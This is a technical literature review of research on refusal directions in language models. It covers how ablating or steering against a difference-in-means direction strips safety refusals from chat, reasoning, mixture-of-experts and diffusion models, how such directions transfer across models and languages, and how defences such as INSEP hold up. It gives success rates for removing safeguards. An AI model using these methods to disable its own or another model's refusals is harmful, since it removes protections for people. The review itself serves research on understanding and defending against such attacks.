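Hildebrandt and colleagues argued in 2025 that refusal has nonlinear structure, meaning that no fixed set of directions fully describes it. In an extreme case, activations might average (4, 5) on half the harmful prompts, (−2, −3) on the other half, and (1, 1) on harmless prompts. The overall harmful average would then also be (1, 1), so the difference in means would be zero. A model could still refuse all the harmful prompts based on how far their activations lie from (1, 1). Since the difference in means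 works on so many models, refusal in those models can't be entirely of this kind. But a linear edit can also succeed on a curved boundary if it moves activations far enough to cross it, so successful ablations don't rule out milder nonlinear structure.

Most of these accounts are compatible. A model could have a cone of working directions, one much stronger than the rest, with a neutral point on each that isn't at zero. It could also process those directions nonlinearly, as the interference between perpendicular directions suggests. The evidence contradicts a strict reading of "mediated by a single direction", in which no other direction would work, but not the weaker claim that Arditi and colleagues demonstrated, that each model has at least one working direction.

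### What happens when training changes

If refusal training creates the direction, different training should create a different direction, or one that is harder to remove. Labunets worked out how this might happen and tested it on OLMo-2 1B, a small model whose developer released checkpoints from several stages of training.

The argument starts from the first word of a refusal. During fine-tuning, each example pushes the model towards the next token in the target answer. At the final layer, a training step on the first token pushes the activation in the direction

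w(target token) − average of w over the tokens the model currently predicts

where w is the vector the model uses to score a token. If every refusal in the training data begins with "I", as in "I'm sorry", then w(target token) is the same for every harmful prompt, and training pushes all of their activations much the same way. This could produce a single dominant refusal direction even if the prompts had little else in common.

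To measure how concentrated the changes are, Labunets used stable rank. It compares the total size of a set of vectors with their size along the strongest direction:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) / σ₁²

Here σ₁ measures the strength along the strongest direction, σ₂ along the next strongest perpendicular one, and so on. Stable rank is 1 if all the vectors lie along one line, and it rises as they spread out. For the first tokens of refusals, stable rank equals one divided by the share of the most common token, so it is 1.25 if 80% of refusals begin with "I" and 4 if refusals are split equally among four first tokens.

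In OLMo-2, Labunets took the activations on 60 harmful prompts and subtracted the average activation on harmless prompts. The differences had a stable rank of about 1 to 3, so the strongest direction accounted for at least about a third of their total squared magnitude. The changes that a small refusal-training step would cause had a similar stable rank, and their average was partly aligned with the refusal direction. We would expect some alignment if such steps had created the direction, but it was only partial and varied between layers.

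The checkpoints also suggest that training creates the direction. Labunets used the usual method and found no working refusal direction in the base model, which hardly refused anything. One appeared after supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which a model learns from example answers. The direction stayed nearly the same through later stages, but ablating it had a larger effect. Each stage changed both the data and the training objective, so it isn't clear which caused these changes.

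In a more direct test, Labunets fine-tuned separate copies of the model to refuse 40 chemistry questions that it would normally answer. Depending on the copy, the refusals began with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different tokens. Training continued until each copy refused about 60% of the questions. The copies trained on more varied openings had a higher stable rank, and ablation reduced their refusals less. Every copy was trained on the same questions, so this is fairly good evidence that the wording of refusals affects how easily ablating one direction removes them.

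This is one experiment on a very small model. Labunets used the same prompts to estimate each direction and test its removal, and removed only one direction at a time. Varied openings might have moved some of the refusal signal into other directions that an attacker could also remove. Labunets does not consider varied refusals a complete defence.

The training method also matters in larger models. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three versions of each of the base models Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse, using a different method for each version. One version learned by imitating example answers. Another imitated answers that began with written reasoning about whether the request was safe. The third was trained with ORPO, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

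In all three models, each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from the other methods'. Plain imitation and ORPO gave the most similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.72 to 0.8 in the later layers of Gemma, while imitation with written reasoning differed more from both. The two imitation versions used the same prompts, so the written reasoning is a likely cause of the difference between them. ORPO used about 11,000 prompts and the other methods used 20,000, so its effect is harder to separate from the effect of the data. Nguyen and colleagues steered their models but did not ablate the directions, so they did not test whether one method makes refusal harder to remove.

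The effect of steering depended heavily on the base model, so training method explains only part of how a model responds. Adding the direction at the higher of two strengths reduced the score of the Llama version trained by plain imitation from 35.5% to 0% on a set of general-knowledge questions. In Gemma, the same kind of steering left general-knowledge scores roughly stable.

Developers can also change the text on which they pretrain the model. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) compared six versions of the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2. One was trained on unfiltered text and another only on text that a classifier rated safe. For the others, the training text also included unsafe passages rewritten as educational or cautionary text, tags that marked harmful content, example refusals, or all of these. The version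 with safe and rewritten text refused more harmful prompts than any other before ablation, but lost many of those refusals afterwards. The versions that also had tags or example refusals lost fewer, and the version with all of these additions lost the fewest.

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that combining several kinds of safety data spreads the safety signal more widely. There is reason to doubt this, because they used only 50 harmful prompts per model. They also call training on refusals alone fragile, although none of their six versions had example refusals without the rewritten text.

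The larger problem is that they centred the harmful and harmless activations separately, each on its own average, and then took the direction of greatest remaining variation. The centring removes the difference between the averages, which is what the usual method measures. In the two-number model, both averages would become (0, 0). The direction they removed may therefore have had little to do with refusal. Their Qwen3 model lost no refusals, although Qwen3-8B was among the most susceptible models in the comparison by Hadetskyi and colleagues. The same flaw could explain some of the apparent robustness of the safety-pretrained models.

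Latent adversarial training aims to make a model more robust by disturbing its activations during training and teaching it to refuse anyway. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) applied it to Llama-2-7B-chat, which made the model's refusal representation more concentrated. Ablating the model's own refusal direction then did more damage to it than the same procedure did to two models fine-tuned in other ways, apparently because the more concentrated representation was easier to target.

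*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) reports that fine-tuning unrelated to refusal can also shift the layer and token position at which researchers find the refusal direction. In a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on medical text, the original model's direction still restored refusals, but it worked best when applied at the layer identified in the fine-tuned model.

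### Defences as experiments

Several teams have trained models to withstand ablation. These defences also test theories about refusal. If changing a single property of the training makes ablation fail, that property was probably part of what made refusal easy to remove.

Yu and colleagues' refusal feature adversarial training removes the refusal direction during training and teaches the model to refuse harmful prompts without it. If it works, the model must have learned another way to represent the decision to refuse. Yu and colleagues report that the trained models refused at most 0.1% of 5,700 ordinary exam questions, which are an easy test of over-refusal.

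In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that short, formulaic refusals leave a signal that is easy to isolate. They therefore fine-tuned three models on longer refusals, which gave a neutral overview of the topic, then an explicit refusal, then an ethical reason. The training data paired 4,289 harmful prompts with such refusals and added 5,711 ordinary instructions.

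After ablation, the original Llama-2-7B refused 20.7% of harmful prompts and the retrained model refused 92.7%. The figures were 15.1% and 90.9% for Qwen2.5-3B, and 13.6% and 96.7% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Retraining alone cost about one point on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Ablating the retrained models did more damage. Llama's MMLU score fell from 46.4 to 41.8, and a judge rated only 89.1% of its answers coherent. A defence could reasonably aim for this, since an attacker who removes refusal would also damage the model.

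It is less clear that the longer refusals were responsible. The undefended models had no extra training, and Abu Shairah and colleagues did not train a comparison model on the same prompts with short refusals, so some of the gain may come from additional safety training of any kind. They also offer a geometric explanation, arguing that the retrained models keep harmful and harmless prompts further apart after ablation. That holds for both Qwen models but not for Llama, where the distance after ablation was 61 for the retrained model and 83 for the original, even though the original refused far less. Labunets's experiment is better controlled because it varied only the openings, but the effect was on a much smaller scale.

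Other defences are designed to hide the refusal direction. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, edited the weights so that some layers write random vectors in place of the refusal signal and later layers read those vectors correctly. This raised the refusal score after ablation from 5.7 to 7.8 in Llama-3-8B and from −16.0 to −1.3 in Gemma-2-9B, where a higher score means more refusal. However, it also reduced Gemma's accuracy on school mathematics from 56.2% to 33.6%.

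INSEP, from researchers at J.P. Morgan, takes away the difference that the usual method measures. Brugere and colleagues fine-tuned models to make harmful and harmless prompts overlap along the difference in means, while training them to keep their original refusals and ordinary answers. They measured the remaining separation as

d = (difference between the average projection scores)² / (sum of the two variances)

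In the two-number model, the average scores are 6.4 and 1.4. If each set had a variance of 1, d would be 25/2 = 12.5. Moving the averages until they were 1 apart would reduce d to 0.5. A researcher could still compute a difference in means, but it would contain little of what distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones.

The defended models kept refusing after ablation. On Qwen2.5-7B, the defence cut the average harm score under plain ablation from 0.80 to 0.05. Accuracy on MMLU did not drop, and over-refusal rose only from 5.1% to 6.4%. This is the clearest evidence so far that a model can refuse without relying on a large difference in means. It doesn't show whether the model instead relies on other directions, nonlinear structure or both.

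### Different defences, different tests

Comparing the defences is difficult because each team chose its own models, removal method and judge. Brugere and colleagues surveyed earlier papers on defences against ablation and found that none had tested more than one kind of ablation. They then tested INSEP and six older defences against five attacks on eight models. The table gives some of their results for Qwen2.5-7B. The first three numeric columns are harm scores (lower is safer), and the last is the share of coherent answers.

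| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Plain ablation | Affine edit | Several directions | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 99% |
| Refusal feature adversarial training | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 99% |
| Refusal aliases | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 54% |
| INSEP | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 100% |

Adversarial training barely helped against plain ablation here, and the other two edits produced more harmful answers in the adversarially trained model than in the undefended one. Refusal aliases gave very low harm scores, the lowest of any model tested, but largely because the model often stopped producing sensible text.

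Brugere and colleagues combined the measures into one score, which multiplies safety by the worst of three quality measures and by the share of general knowledge the model kept. Every defence except INSEP scored below the undefended model on at least one of the eight models, and adversarial training did so on five. Brugere and colleagues also cite a defence that withstood the removal of one direction but failed when attackers removed several. Some published defences have therefore failed under stronger or different tests.

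These results come from a team promoting its own defence, INSEP. The team ran the older methods at their published default settings, which may not have suited the models tested. Tuning the settings improved most methods' combined scores, in one case by 0.32. One older defence scored 0.46 on Qwen2.5-7B at its default settings and 0.76 after tuning, much closer to INSEP's 0.86. One of the five attacks also starts the model's answer with words of agreement, and only INSEP trains against that directly. Brugere and colleagues did not re-test the longer refusals of Abu Shairah and colleagues, so the evidence for that result still comes from one kind of ablation.

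Most of the attacks tested on INSEP estimated the refusal direction from prompts that largely overlapped with its training data, although it also remained effective when the prompts were entirely separate. Nobody has reported what happens when an attacker optimises a new direction on the defended model, as Wollschläger and colleagues did on undefended ones. INSEP makes it harder to remove refusal using a refusal direction, but anyone with the weights can still remove it by fine-tuning. After a short period of harmful fine-tuning, a defended Llama-3.2-1B had a harm score of 0.72, compared with 0.73 for the undefended version.

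The most useful finding for future models is that the refusal direction depends partly on how the developer taught the model to refuse. A model trained on short refusals with the same few openings will probably have a dominant direction that is fairly easy to find, but one trained on more varied refusals, or trained to withstand ablation, may not. Developers have no general reason to adopt either kind of training as their models become more capable, which fits the uneven results in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*.

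## Reasoning models and text-diffusion models

An ordinary chat model starts its answer as soon as it has read the request, whereas a reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, often several paragraphs long. This makes reasoning models a different test for refusal directions, because every token of the reasoning becomes input for the tokens after it. If a researcher steers a model away from refusing but its reasoning already contains a sentence such as "this is illegal, so I should decline", the model may still refuse because of that sentence. The edited Llama 2 models behaved similarly when their system prompt included an instruction to avoid harmful content, but in a reasoning model the instruction can come from the model's own text.

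### Steering with and without the reasoning

Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, separated these two influences in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model fine-tuned on reasoning written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. They used 100 harmful prompts that the model normally refused. They computed a difference-in-means direction at the end of the prompt and steered against it, while varying how they handled the reasoning.

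| Steering during the answer | Reasoning | Harmful prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original, held fixed | 39% |
| Yes | Removed | 70% |
| Yes | Rewritten under steering | 94% |
| No | Rewritten under steering | 48% |

Holding the original reasoning fixed tests how well steering works against text that leads towards refusal. A direction taken from the end of the reasoning did about as well, at 43%. Removing the reasoning raised the figure to 70%, so the reasoning had apparently been preserving some refusals. The paper has no condition that removes the reasoning without steering, so part of the rise could come from the removal itself. That seems unlikely, because *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) found that cutting the reasoning short made poorly aligned reasoning models refuse more often.

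The 94% comes from steering the model while it wrote both the reasoning and the answer. This most closely matches how researchers steer ordinary chat models, which also write all their output under steering. Yang and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes a model more resistant to changes in its activations alone. But the resistance appeared when the reasoning was already written or missing, and it mostly vanished when the model wrote new reasoning under steering.

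In the last condition, they gave the steered reasoning to the unsteered model, which answered 48% of the prompts, about half as many as with steering and the steered reasoning together. Between them, steering alone and the steered reasoning alone got answers to at most 87 of the 100 prompts. If the steering settings were the same throughout, at least 7 prompts therefore needed both.

All of these figures come from one model with 8 billion parameters. The judge agreed with human labels on 86% of 50 responses, so its errors could easily explain the gap between 39% and 43%, but not the gap between 39% and 94%. The 0% baseline is also surprising, because Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) found in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that the same model refused only 39% of their prompts. They included borderline requests and sampled answers at random, whereas Yang and colleagues always took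 the most likely next token. The balance between text and activations might differ for requests that the model refuses only sometimes.

### When the outcome is settled

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested how much a model's refusal depends on the reasoning it happens to write. For each prompt, they generated five chains of thought and five answers from each chain, and scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). If one chain always led to refusal and another always to compliance, the scores would vary across the prompt's 25 answers but not within either chain.

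Holding the chain of thought fixed cut the average standard deviation from 0.212 to 0.108 in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and from 0.045 to 0.003 in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The reasoning therefore affects the outcome in both models, but GPT-OSS-20B's outcomes varied little to begin with because it refused most of the prompts regardless of its reasoning.

They then examined prompts whose outcome depended heavily on the chain. In the DeepSeek model, the first sentence of the chain often determined the outcome. For one prompt, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average scores of 0.98 and 0.00. The same openings had broadly similar effects in a second model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was determined more gradually.

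Evidence also suggests that models often settle on refusing or complying before they write any reasoning. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained a classifier on the activation at the first reasoning token in four models, none of them DeepSeek's. The classifier predicted eventual refusal with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95, while one given only the token itself did little better than chance. When they fixed the first fifth of the reasoning, different continuations nearly always led to the same outcome. Turning reasoning on changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of prompts.

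This is compatible with the steering results. An early activation can predict a refusal because it shapes the reasoning, which then keeps the model inclined to refuse. Yang and colleagues inserted text that the model would not normally have written, so their results show that the text can change the outcome, but don't show how often it does so in ordinary use. It probably makes little difference for most prompts, and matters most for requests that the model might either answer or refuse.

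Yin and colleagues tracked a refusal score through the chain of thought. In poorly aligned models, including DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the score stayed high during the reasoning and then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Well-aligned models showed little or no drop. They interpret this as an intention to refuse that the model suppresses at the end. However, they trained the classifier that produces the score to separate refusals of harmful prompts from ordinary conversations, which also differ in subject. A high score during the reasoning may only mean that the model has detected a harmful topic. They have better evidence for the drop itself, because disabling a few attention heads that lowered the score cut the rate of harmful answers to below 10%.

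### Removing a direction from reasoning models

Yamaguchi and colleagues also repeated the ablation experiment on four reasoning models. They computed a refusal direction by contrasting prompts that a model consistently refused with harmful or borderline prompts that it consistently answered. This direction should follow refusal more closely than one computed from the usual contrast between harmful and harmless prompts. They computed one version from the end of the prompt and another from the reasoning. The two versions were quite different, but ablating either one reduced refusals.

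| Model | Prompts refused before | After, direction from prompt | After, direction from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.7% | 10.1% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29.8% | 4.1% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 8.5% | 7.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.4% | 7.0% | 3.5% |

The table makes the method look more reliable than it was. A prompt counted as refused only if its answers scored below 0.4 on average, so a model could refuse a prompt half the time and still be counted as complying. On 24 prompts that all four models had refused before ablation, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B averaged only 0.5 to 0.6 afterwards. With the prompt-based direction, GPT-OSS-20B also failed to finish its reasoning in 40% of attempts on those prompts, sometimes because it got stuck in a loop.

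Ablation typically lowered the models' scores on difficult mathematics, science and reasoning tests by 5% to 30% of their original values. Arditi and colleagues measured much smaller changes, of at most 1.5 percentage points, on their three main capability tests, but those were different tests. A small disturbance has more chances to cause errors when a model reasons at length, so the larger drops may be due more to long reasoning than to how reasoning models represent refusal.

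The informal post that estimated that single-direction ablation works only up to about 4 billion parameters also covers Qwen3 reasoning models. Its author sorted about 1,200 harmful prompts by topic and computed a direction for each topic. Ablating one direction was not enough in the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, but ablating several reduced refusals. General knowledge scores dropped only in the largest model, though the test had just 100 questions.

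Part of the argument for several directions was that classifiers trained from different random starting points found different directions. In the comments, the author attributed this largely to poor data. The original set had about 120 prompts, mostly on cybersecurity, and the larger set still lacked variety. The size threshold also looks doubtful, since Yamaguchi and colleagues used one direction to reduce the share of prompts that Qwen3-8B refused from 60% to 7.5%.

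*Refusal Steering* (2025) makes a related claim about Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, a larger reasoning model. It argues that refusal does not lie in a single direction because the entries of its steering vector, sorted by size, shrink gradually. That doesn't follow, because a single direction can use many entries, just as r = (3, 4) uses both in the two-number model.

### Mixture-of-experts models

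Many recent large models, including some of the reasoning models above, use a mixture-of-experts design. In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through the same feed-forward network in each layer. A mixture-of-experts model has many such networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The layer adds up their outputs:

y = p₁E₁(x) + p₂E₂(x) + … + pₖEₖ(x)

where x is the incoming activation, E₁ to Eₖ are the chosen experts and the p's are the router's weights. Different prompts can therefore take different routes through the network, which might have left no common direction to remove.

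Tests of this are hard to find, but those that exist suggest that the basic method still works. In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) steered GPT-OSS-20B, Mixtral 8x7B and OLMoE under three system prompts. The models answered 66% to 94% of harmful prompts with steering, compared with 0% to 64% without it. In *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, Shi, Chen and Shen (2026) report that directional ablation lowered refusals in a much larger model, with 320 billion parameters, by 41 to 89 percentage points across seven benchmarks, though refusals persisted for some categories of harmful content.

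Marbut and colleagues then asked whether a few experts are responsible for refusal. They computed directions from the outputs of single experts and compared the success rate of steering with each direction to that of steering on the whole layer. On average, the best single expert achieved 78% of the whole-layer success rate when chosen from all layers, and 54% when chosen only from the layer where whole-layer steering worked best.

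These percentages overstate the effect because they include harmful answers that the models gave without steering. Mixtral, for example, answered 46% of harmful prompts unsteered and 45% with the fixed-layer expert, yet this counts as recovering 49% of the effect. Subtracting the baselines lowers the two averages to about 73% and 45%. At the fixed layer, a single expert had no useful effect in Mixtral under any system prompt.

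Earlier researchers had identified "safety experts" that the router selects more often for harmful prompts. Directions from these experts worked better for steering than directions from randomly chosen experts in only one model, GPT-OSS-20B. The router may respond to the topic of a request, while refusal depends on something else.

Single experts at the fixed layer also did worse when the system prompt included an instruction to be safe. Marbut and colleagues suggest that attention carries refusals prompted by written instructions, while the experts store refusal behaviour learned in training. They did not test attention separately, but the idea would fit with Llama 2 continuing to refuse under its default system prompt.

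### Models that fill in blanks

Reasoning models and mixture-of-experts models still generate text from left to right, and each activation can depend only on the text before it. A masked diffusion language model instead starts with an answer made up entirely of blanks, predicts all the missing tokens at once, keeps some of the predictions and repeats the process until no blanks remain. It can fill in a word near the end before one near the beginning, and every activation can depend on text on both sides.

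Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (*Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, 2025) computed a difference-in-means direction from the prompts alone and removed it during every round of filling in masked tokens. In LLaDA-8B, refusals of harmful prompts fell from 97% to 0%, and the share of answers that Llama Guard 2 rated safe fell from 99% to 16%. LLaDA-1.5 gave similar results. A third model, MMaDA, is a weaker test because it refused only 26% of the prompts before the intervention. By contrast, LLaDA-8B still refused 96% of the time when given nonsense suffixes of the kind that jailbroke Vicuna.

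The researchers also found a working direction in LLaDA at the formatting tokens before the user's request, and it cut refusals to 4%. This is possible because LLaDA's activations at those tokens can draw on the whole prompt. In an ordinary model, they contain no information about the request that follows, so a direction taken there would be useless.

Removing the direction in the early rounds produced most of the effect, while removing it only in the last few rounds had little effect. The tokens that the model fills in first probably constrain the rest, much as the opening sentence did in the DeepSeek model.

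Shnaidman and colleagues tested whether removing the direction stops refusals, but not whether adding it causes them, and they did not measure the effect on general abilities. In one of their samples, the model answers a question about stealing medical records with advice on where to put a fire alarm, so some answers that count as successes may be useless. A later defence, *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), uses one direction to detect harmful content as the answer is filled in, which determines how strongly to steer, and another to steer the answer towards refusal.

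Shnaidman and colleagues next tested whether refusal directions transfer between English and Chinese in LLaDA-8B, which its developers trained largely on those two languages. A direction found on English prompts cut the share of safe answers to Chinese translations from 99% to 31%. A direction found on Chinese prompts cut it from 100% to 9% in English. Refusals, counted by phrase matching, fell to 1% and 3%, but the list contained only English phrases, so the safety ratings are more reliable for Chinese. The paper may have swapped the English and Chinese baselines, since those listed for Chinese exactly match its main English test, but both are close to 100%, so a swap would hardly affect the result. At least in this model, English and Chinese seem to share much of what controls refusal.

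The same vector had no measurable effect in Llama-3-8B. Shnaidman and colleagues take this as a sign that the two architectures represent safety differently, but the experiment can't separate the effect of architecture from that of training. LLaDA-8B and Llama-3-8B were trained separately, so their activations could encode the same information along different directions, as in the rotated two-number model. To isolate the effect of architecture, researchers would first have to map the vector from one model to the other, as Bosco and Srinivasan did for Falcon-Mamba.

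## Directions applied in another model or another language

Copying a direction unchanged from one model to another, as Shnaidman and colleagues did, is unlikely to work. Activations often differ in length between models, with 2,304 entries in Gemma-2 2B and 3,584 in Gemma-2 9B. Even when the lengths match, the entries don't correspond, because each model starts training from its own random numbers and nothing in training makes entry 700 play the same role in two models.

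Using one model's refusal direction in another model requires a map from the first model's activation space to the second's. Applying a direction across languages is easier, because prompts in German and Thai, for example, pass through the same layers of the same model.

### Mapping one model onto another

To fit a map, researchers run the same texts through both models. They record an activation x in the donor model, which supplies the direction, and an activation y in the receiving model. They then look for the matrix A and the constant vector b that best predict y from x:

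y = Ax + b

The matrix turns and stretches the donor's space and gives the result the right length, while the constant shifts every activation by the same amount. As Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, point out, the constant drops out when researchers map a steering vector, because a steering vector is a difference between activations:

(Ax₁ + b) − (Ax₂ + b) = A(x₁ − x₂)

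Suppose the rotated two-number model also adds 10 to its first number. Its harmful prompts then average (5, 4) and its harmless ones average (9, 1). The difference is still (−4, 3), the same as rotating r = (3, 4) without adding 10.

A detector needs a different rule. To score an activation from the receiving model, researchers map it back into the donor and take the dot product there. If the receiving model's activations are the donor's with the first number doubled, the steering vector (3, 4) becomes (6, 4). The same vector used as a detector becomes (1.5, 4), because 1.5 times the doubled number equals 3 times the original. The two rules give the same vector only in special cases, such as when the map between the models is a pure rotation.

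### Refusal vectors in two Gemma models

Bello and colleagues tested whether steering vectors transfer between models, both for refusal and for talking about dogs. For refusal, they computed vectors in the chat versions of Gemma-2 2B and 9B, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, and mapped each model's vector to the other model. They then steered each model away from refusing, once with its own vector and once with the mapped one. The two vectors had about the same effect at a range of strengths.

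The test used only 15 answers at each strength. For a rate near 50%, the standard error is then about 13 percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a 20-point gap between the mapped and native vectors. The test also had no random vector for comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the activations in general.

There is more data on behaviours other than refusal. Bello and colleagues compared how the 9B model responded to its own vectors and to those mapped from the 2B model, using 13 sets of multiple-choice questions on topics such as narcissism and self-awareness. The average correlation ranged from 0.73 to 0.98 across behaviours. They propose that such maps exist for models that share a tokenizer and training data, which is a much narrower claim than saying that all chat models share a refusal direction.

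The paper's formula for a mapped steering vector, Av + b, puzzlingly includes the constant b, which should cancel. In the rotated and shifted two-number model, this would turn (3, 4) into (6, 3) instead of (−4, 3), which points partly the wrong way. If the code follows the formula, every mapped vector contains the same component, whatever behaviour it is meant to produce. The close match with native vectors suggests that this component did little harm, but the paper could have confirmed this by sending a random vector through the same map.

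### Which layer corresponds to which

Mapping a direction between models also requires choosing a layer in each. Bello and colleagues used layer 20 in both models, about three-quarters of the way through the small Gemma but about halfway through the large one. Other researchers pair layers at the same relative depth. Both approaches assume that each layer has a single counterpart in the other model.

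Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, dropped that assumption. Their map, MATCHA, first blends the donor's layers to approximate each layer of the receiving model:

blend for layer k = α₁ × (donor layer 1) + α₂ × (donor layer 2) + …

For each prompt, a small network computes the weights α, which sum to 1. Another step, the same for all layers, then converts the blend into the receiving model's space.

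MATCHA was tested on 42 ordered pairs of models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. A mapped activation passed if it was closer to the receiving model's activation for the same prompt than to its activations for other prompts. When mapping from a shallower model to a deeper one, 81% of MATCHA's activations passed, compared with 69% for the best alternative, which paired layers by relative depth. MATCHA blended several neighbouring donor layers for each receiving layer, and these blends followed depth only roughly. Allowing only one donor layer per receiving layer made the maps less accurate.

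Refusal vectors also transferred better with MATCHA than with any of the other maps. Averaged over the model pairs, vectors mapped with MATCHA produced the most harmful answers on three collections of harmful prompts. Sudakov and colleagues treat the effect of a model's native vector as the upper bound. The result is more informative because they fitted the maps on about a thousand general-purpose prompts rather than on a contrast between harmful and harmless ones.

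Cristofano (2026), in *Universal Refusal Circuits Across LLMs*, also reports transfer between models of different families and architectures, but does not claim that this transfer will hold for every future model.

### How much of the success belongs to the map?

The choice of texts matters because a fitted map can produce the receiving model's refusal direction by itself. Suppose researchers fit the map on the same harmful and harmless prompts that define the refusal direction. If the map predicts those activations well, it sends the donor's harmful average to the receiver's harmful average, and does the same for the harmless ones. Subtracting gives

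A × r(donor) ≈ r(receiver)

A map from Gemma-2 2B's activations to Gemma-2 9B's can easily fit well. It has 2,304 adjustable weights for each entry of the activation it predicts, so without further restrictions it could fit a few hundred prompts perfectly. A refusal direction would then transfer even if the models shared nothing except that each reacts differently to harmful and harmless prompts.

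Oozeer and colleagues may have run into this problem in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (2025). According to Bello and colleagues, the paper mainly used a nonlinear map, which is more flexible still, and trained it on the data that supplied its steering vectors. The paper's results with affine maps were mixed or negative.

Bosco and Srinivasan fitted their linear map on harmful and harmless prompts and used a pure rotation as a stricter test. The table shows how often models gave unsafe answers to harmful prompts after the researchers removed a direction rotated from Llama-3.1-8B. RWKV-6 is a recurrent model, and Zamba2 combines Mamba layers with attention.

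| Receiving model | Before | Mapped refusal direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba | 10.5% | 44.0% | 9.0% |
| RWKV-6 | 3.0% | 54.7% | 32.3% |
| Zamba2, Mamba layers | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |
| Zamba2, attention layers | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |

The RWKV-6 row shows that removing a random direction produced more than half of the rise from 3.0% to 54.7%. Without this control, the whole rise would be attributed to the refusal direction. In Falcon-Mamba, removing a random direction had no effect, and the mapped direction worked about as well as the model's own, which gave 41.5%.

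These results show that the mapped direction is special, but not that the models share it. Bosco and Srinivasan argue that a rotation isn't flexible enough to create a refusal direction. A rotation can't stretch the space, but it can turn any single direction into any other. If they fitted the rotation on the same harmful and harmless prompts, as their set-up suggests, then aligning the difference between harmful and harmless prompts across the models would have been a main part of the fit.

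Their other checks leave the same gap. When they fitted the rotation on mismatched prompts, a mapped harm detector's AUROC fell to 0.33, but mismatching may also mix up harmful and harmless activations. When they held out the hardest category of prompts, the mapped detector and the receiving model's own detector both dropped, to 0.75 and 0.78. They take this as evidence that the map had not merely found the receiving model's own direction, but a map that had done so would produce the same pattern. They also removed any component along the receiving model's refusal direction from the random vectors, which makes the comparison cleaner but would hide a map that gave every vector some refusal component.

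Sadeghi and Becker avoided most of these problems by fitting their maps on Wikipedia text, with no examples of the concepts they wanted to transfer. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models from different families, but not the refusal of harmful requests. Mapped detectors kept 81% to 91% of the native detectors' advantage over chance, and mapped steering vectors had 44% to 93% of the native vectors' effect. When they steered models towards saying "I don't know", mapped vectors had 30% to 79% of the native effect. The maps were less accurate on the test texts than on Wikipedia, so part of the loss may come from the maps rather than from differences between the models.

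A convincing test for refusal would use a map fitted on neutral text, unaltered random vectors passed through the same map, and several hundred harmful prompts. Existing evidence suggests that this test would show partial transfer. Bello and colleagues and Sudakov and colleagues fitted their maps on fairly general text, and those maps probably could not transfer refusal vectors at all if the models had nothing in common.

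Someone who only wants a working detector may not care why a transferred direction succeeds. Bosco and Srinivasan built two detectors of harmful prompts for Falcon-Mamba, using a few labelled prompts either to map a direction from Llama or to compute a new one. On a kind of harm absent from those prompts, the mapped detector caught 74.2% of harmful prompts and the new one caught 62.8%, both at a 5% false-alarm rate. The mapped detector also benefited from plentiful labels in Llama, and it had no advantage on kinds of harm that the labelled prompts covered.

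### One model, fourteen languages

Within one model, researchers can apply a direction found in one language to prompts in another without any map. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, machine-translated English prompts into 13 other languages. They measured compliance, the share of 572 harmful prompts that a model did not refuse, by translating its answers back into English and classifying them with WildGuard.

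At baseline, the models refused more reliably in some languages than in others. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9% of the prompts in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Gemma-2-9B was safer overall but still complied with 56.6% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues call a language "safety-aligned" if the model reliably refuses harmful requests in it, so a language can be safety-aligned in one model and not in another.

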